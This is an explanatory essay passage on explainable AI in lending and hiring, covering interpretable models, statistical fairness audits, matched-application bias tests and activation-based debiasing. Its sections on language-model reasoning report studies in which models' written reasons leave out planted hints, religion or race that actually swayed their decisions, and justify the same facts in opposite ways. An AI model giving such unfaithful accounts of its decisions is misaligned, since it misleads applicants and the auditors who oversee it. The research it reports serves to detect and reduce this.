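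Other results suggest that choosing an interpretable model sacrifices only a little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural model for tables that beat ordinary interpretable models on nearly all its datasets and came close to the opaque ones, which implies that the ordinary interpretable models had been sacrificing some performance. Opaque models are also improving. On *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tasks, neural models now match or beat the tree-based methods that long dominated tabular data, and combining several models can improve results dramatically.

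A bank therefore has to find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a readable model on its own data. Rudin proposes two laws that would make it do so. The stronger would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. The weaker would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker law seems easier to enforce, but a company that sells opaque models has little reason to try hard with readable ones. No readable method is reliably best at yes-or-no predictions, so a half-hearted attempt with one of them would prove little. Rudin hopes that the risk of public criticism would push companies to make an honest effort.

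#### Where readable models work

Readable models suit tables because each column already means something to people. Photographs consist of pixels, and Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a single pixel gives no clue to why a model made its decision. A linear model of a chest X-ray could have a visible coefficient for every pixel and still be useless to a radiologist. The problem is milder for text because words have meanings, although "not" can reverse the rest of a sentence. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having them compare new cases with known ones.

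*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that such models cannot solve many interesting problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The jurors who voted for the unexplained stroke and kidney systems reasoned similarly.

People may also fail to understand a model that experts consider readable. *No silver bullet* observes that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that such models need explaining too. Bell and colleagues asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output and identify its most important feature. On average, they did no better with readable models than with opaque ones, and they found the readable ones more confusing. They often picked the feature at the top of a decision tree, whether or not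 it mattered most.

The second task was confusing because it showed people one student or house but asked about the model as a whole. Everyone had also received a summary of which features mattered overall, so even the opaque models were partly explained. The study is good evidence that publishing a formula will not by itself inform the public, but it does not weaken the case for readable models that an inspector or an applicant's lawyer can check line by line.

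### Comparing outcomes

Auditors who compare a model's decisions for different groups usually calculate one figure, such as women's approval rate divided by men's, and check it against a threshold such as the US guideline of 0.8. Ferrara argues that this ignores chance. Suppose every applicant to a bank has a 50% chance of approval, regardless of sex, and only 20 women apply. If the bank approves half the men, there is still a 13% chance that it will approve seven or fewer of the women, which puts the ratio below 0.8. But if 10,000 women apply and the bank approves 41% of them and half the men, the ratio is 0.82 and the bank passes, although chance could not plausibly explain a gap that size.

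Ferrara therefore recommends statistical tests that adapt to group size and can give an inconclusive result when there is too little data. This matters most for people who belong to several minorities, since each further division leaves smaller groups. Another of Ferrara's methods accounts for legitimate differences between groups, but someone must first decide which features are permitted to explain them. The method removes from both the ranking and the protected attribute whatever those features can predict, then checks whether the remainders are still related.

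Testers can also check for discrimination by changing one attribute and keeping everything else equal. In a 2003 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up CVs with either white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Such tests are easy to run on software, because the tester can submit the same CV thousands of times with different names.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated even the choice of what to test. Their program uses a language model to read about 30 applications and suggest features that might affect decisions. For each feature, the program writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and submits both to the model under test. It counts the pairs in which only the first version succeeds and the pairs in which only the second does. A language model can answer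 the same question differently on different occasions, so a single differing pair proves little. But chance differences should be about equally common in both directions, so a clear imbalance suggests that the feature affects decisions. Because the program tests many features, it applies a stricter standard of evidence to each one.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found effects of sex, race and religion that earlier researchers had looked for by hand, as well as effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that those researchers had not looked for. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, so a person must still judge, for example, whether an employer may reasonably prefer Spanish speakers.

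#### Passing a test that is too easy

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how a matched test can give false reassurance. They gave language models real IT CVs with names that signalled race and sex, and asked which candidates to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In this simple setting the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found.

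Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When given Meta's details, three leading commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points if they answered only yes or no. One smaller model's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

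The largest gaps reached 12 points. They consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's text included phrases praising diversity, but removing them made little difference.

An employer that had run only the simple test would have had good evidence for the wrong conclusion. Even the more realistic tests generally lacked a detailed job description. Regulators who rely on matched applications therefore need to use the employer's actual prompt and repeat the test when the prompt changes.

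These results are of little use to a rejected candidate. If all the reversals went the same way, a 12-point gap means that a different name would have changed the outcome for roughly one candidate in eight, but it does not identify those candidates. The employer could resubmit one person's CV under other names. That person would have strong grounds for complaint if the decision reliably changed, but otherwise they would still not know why they were rejected.

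### Audit, records and appeal

A bank can also try to earn trust through the way it makes decisions. In the 2017 article "Accountable Algorithms", the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its owner accountable. They proposed that institutions prove "procedural regularity", which means that the institutions fixed the rule in advance, applied the same rule to everyone, and did not design it with particular people in mind.

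Cryptography allows an institution to do this without revealing the rule. Before making any decisions, the institution publishes a commitment, a sealed version of the rule that outsiders cannot read and the institution can no longer change. With each decision it provides a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider check that the result follows from the sealed rule and the applicant's data without seeing either. A declined applicant could verify that the bank had not made up a special rule for them. They could not tell whether the rule was any good, so someone with the authority to see it would have to examine it.

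Records also matter when a system fails. Rudin describes a company's air-quality model that Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin doubts that anyone outside the company will ever learn why. If the law had required the company to keep the version of the model, its inputs and its outputs, an investigator could at least have rerun the prediction. Rudin adds that a company can profit from an opaque model without bearing the consequences of its mistakes, as the agencies that rated mortgage products did before the 2008 crisis. An audit with penalties would change that incentive, which an explanation cannot do.

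Unlike an audit, a successful appeal changes the decision for the individual. But appeals give a skewed picture of a system's errors, since people appeal when a bank wrongly refuses them a loan but not when it wrongly grants them one. Still, a bank that logs its reversals will notice if most of them concern, say, self-employed applicants, and can test the model on that group.

Institutions do not fully remove the need to give reasons for decisions. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that accountability goes beyond disclosure because outsiders can question the logic of a decision, which opaque models make difficult. An auditor faces the same difficulty when trying to find out why a model ranked one applicant below another. But Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* warns against treating explainability as a cure-all for governments that use algorithms.

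### Reasons that language models write

A language model can answer that question in fluent English. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. For a loan application, the text might compare the applicant's income with their debts and conclude that the risk is too high. This is closer to what applicants expect from an explanation than a list of numbers is.

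Fluency is no evidence that a language model's explanation matches the computation that produced its decision. Training favours text that resembles human writing and earns approval, which does not require that match. The written reasoning can affect the decision, because the model takes it as input when it generates what follows. But a detail in the application that the reasoning never mentions can influence both the reasoning and the decision.

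In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this by planting irrelevant cues in prompts. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they arranged example questions so that the right answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers but never appeared in the models' reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests, also published in 2023, in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning, cut it short or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after such a change, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

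*Lie to Me* reports that later models, trained specifically to reason at length, are substantially more faithful than ordinary language models. But according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that such models acknowledged relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time.

Reasoning models typically produce a long working text and then a short visible answer, which may be less complete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had swayed one of 12 such models. The working text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates from 19.6% to 94.7% depending on the model. A bank that sends applicants only the visible answer should therefore keep the working text for its auditors.

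*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found that models tend to be less certain of answers when their stated reasoning is less faithful. In one model, unfaithful reasoning was also associated with wrong answers, but this link was much weaker in other models. A bank could use uncertainty to choose cases for human review, but low uncertainty would not establish that the remaining explanations are faithful.

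#### Hidden reasons in loan and hiring decisions

A model's stated reasoning can also omit what influenced its decision in tasks less artificial than exam questions with hints. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, pairs of loan applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision changed within a pair, it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the first application and said that good credit outweighed it in the second.

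Either of those explanations would have satisfied a reader who saw it alone. The discrepancy became visible only because somebody had the matching application.

Stated reasons are sometimes more informative. Arcuschin and colleagues called a bias hidden only if the model cited the factor behind it in at most 30% of the relevant responses. Across the three tasks, most combinations of factor and model that did not receive this label were excluded because the model cited the factor more often than that. However, a model could avoid the label and still leave the factor out of most of its responses.

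Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of biased models for words about race and sex, and had another language model review it. Neither check found any mention of race or sex in a justification. They then looked at the 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4, with its longer reasoning switched on, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. None of the reasoning acknowledged that race or sex had affected the decision.

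How faithfully a model's stated reasons reflect its reasoning may depend on the task. To solve a hard mathematical problem, a model may need to write the steps down, so the text has to contain much of the reasoning behind the answer. But it can judge a CV without writing anything, and nearly every CV contains a respectable reason it could cite for either decision. If so, stated reasons are least reliable for decisions such as hiring and lending, where people most want them.

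### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study and alter a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an application. In four models whose weights are public, Karvonen and Marks used activations to reduce the bias they had found.

They first ran each model on made-up texts that differed in the race or sex of the person described, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, roughly a scale along which the model separates the groups. Suppose texts about white people average 3 on the race scale and texts about Black people average 1. The midpoint is 2. Whenever the model later reads a CV, the method moves its position on that scale to 2 and leaves everything else as it was. In symbols, if v is the list of activations, u the direction (with length 1) and b the midpoint, the new list is

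v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the CV's original position on the scale. They did this in every layer and for every piece of text.

The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. On a standard test of general knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point and the others lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

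The method also worked when the CVs contained no names that signalled race. Karvonen and Marks instead added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Adjusting the race scale, which the researchers had built from other texts, removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the college was acting as a proxy for race inside the model. A comparison of outcomes alone could not have shown whether the models were responding to race or to the colleges' prestige or location.

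A regulator could ask a company to show that neutralising race inside its model barely changes the model's decisions, or could use the technique to find out whether a suspicious feature works as a proxy. But the regulator would need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out their models do not normally give. The study also treated race only as Black or white and sex only as male or female. The method finds only the attributes that someone looks for, so a good result for race is not evidence that the model is fair on disability.

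Karvonen and Marks's method offers a rejected candidate much less, because it removes an influence on the decision without describing what the remaining decision rests on. A candidate could not use "Your CV scored 2.7 on the race direction" to improve an application. An employer could rerun one person's CV with the race direction neutralised and see whether the decision changed, but Karvonen and Marks did not test the method as evidence about individuals. The adjustment also slightly changes the model's other behaviour, so a changed decision might be a side effect.

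### Whether to give up on explainable AI

Some researchers think the effort to explain opaque models to their users should end. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), nearly 50 researchers in all, argue that the field's problems are too deep to repair and that explanations simple enough for users to follow leave out or distort what a neural model does.

They also claim that explaining a model leads to a logical paradox. If an explanation matches the model completely, the model was never opaque and needed no explaining. If it does not, people need a second explanation of how the first relates to the model, then a third, and so on without end.

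Both halves of this argument are wrong. A bank can measure how well an explanation matches its model by running both on 1,000 applications and counting the disagreements. This check doesn't require another explanation, so it stops the regress. An explanation can also be exactly true without being complete. "With £4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" may be true of a neural model that is otherwise opaque.

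Their empirical case is stronger, and much of it agrees with the experiments on overreliance. They cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses were 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased model with explanations. The biased predictions alone could have caused this drop in accuracy, but the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanation with verification. Qualified experts would test systems in their own field, certify the systems' performance, check outputs and keep audit trails. Everyone else would rely on those experts, as patients rely on doctors. Developers would still use tools such as SHAP to find faults in models, but would stop presenting the results to users as explanations.

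This proposal would work best where an expert can check an output soon after the model produces it, as when a pathologist examines tissue that a model has labelled as cancer. A loan officer cannot verify from an application that the applicant will default, so for lending and parole the proposal mostly amounts to certifying the model's average performance. That certification would not give a declined applicant a reason for the decision.

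Afroogh and colleagues consider the objection that experts could check explanations, so there is no need to abolish them. They reply that this would be like improving the walls of a house with bad foundations, and that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only gives a false account more authority.

The best case for repairing explanation methods is that their failures come from how researchers develop them. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) agrees that the methods have had little practical effect, but argues that this is because researchers rarely specify what an explanation is for, make falsifiable claims, or evaluate methods against users' needs. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) adds that explanations become coherent once researchers state their causal assumptions. For example, they would have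 to say whether paying off a debt changes anything else about the applicant.

The evidence favours repairing relevance scores rather than abandoning them, because researchers have worked out when the scores are exact and when they mislead. Since the field can identify its failures this precisely, it is not founded on a paradox. But Afroogh and colleagues have the stronger argument about the scores that banks and hospitals show their staff today, because experiments have found little sign that such scores help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

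European lenders cannot simply choose verification instead, because they must still explain fully automated decisions, as the ruling in CK's case confirmed.
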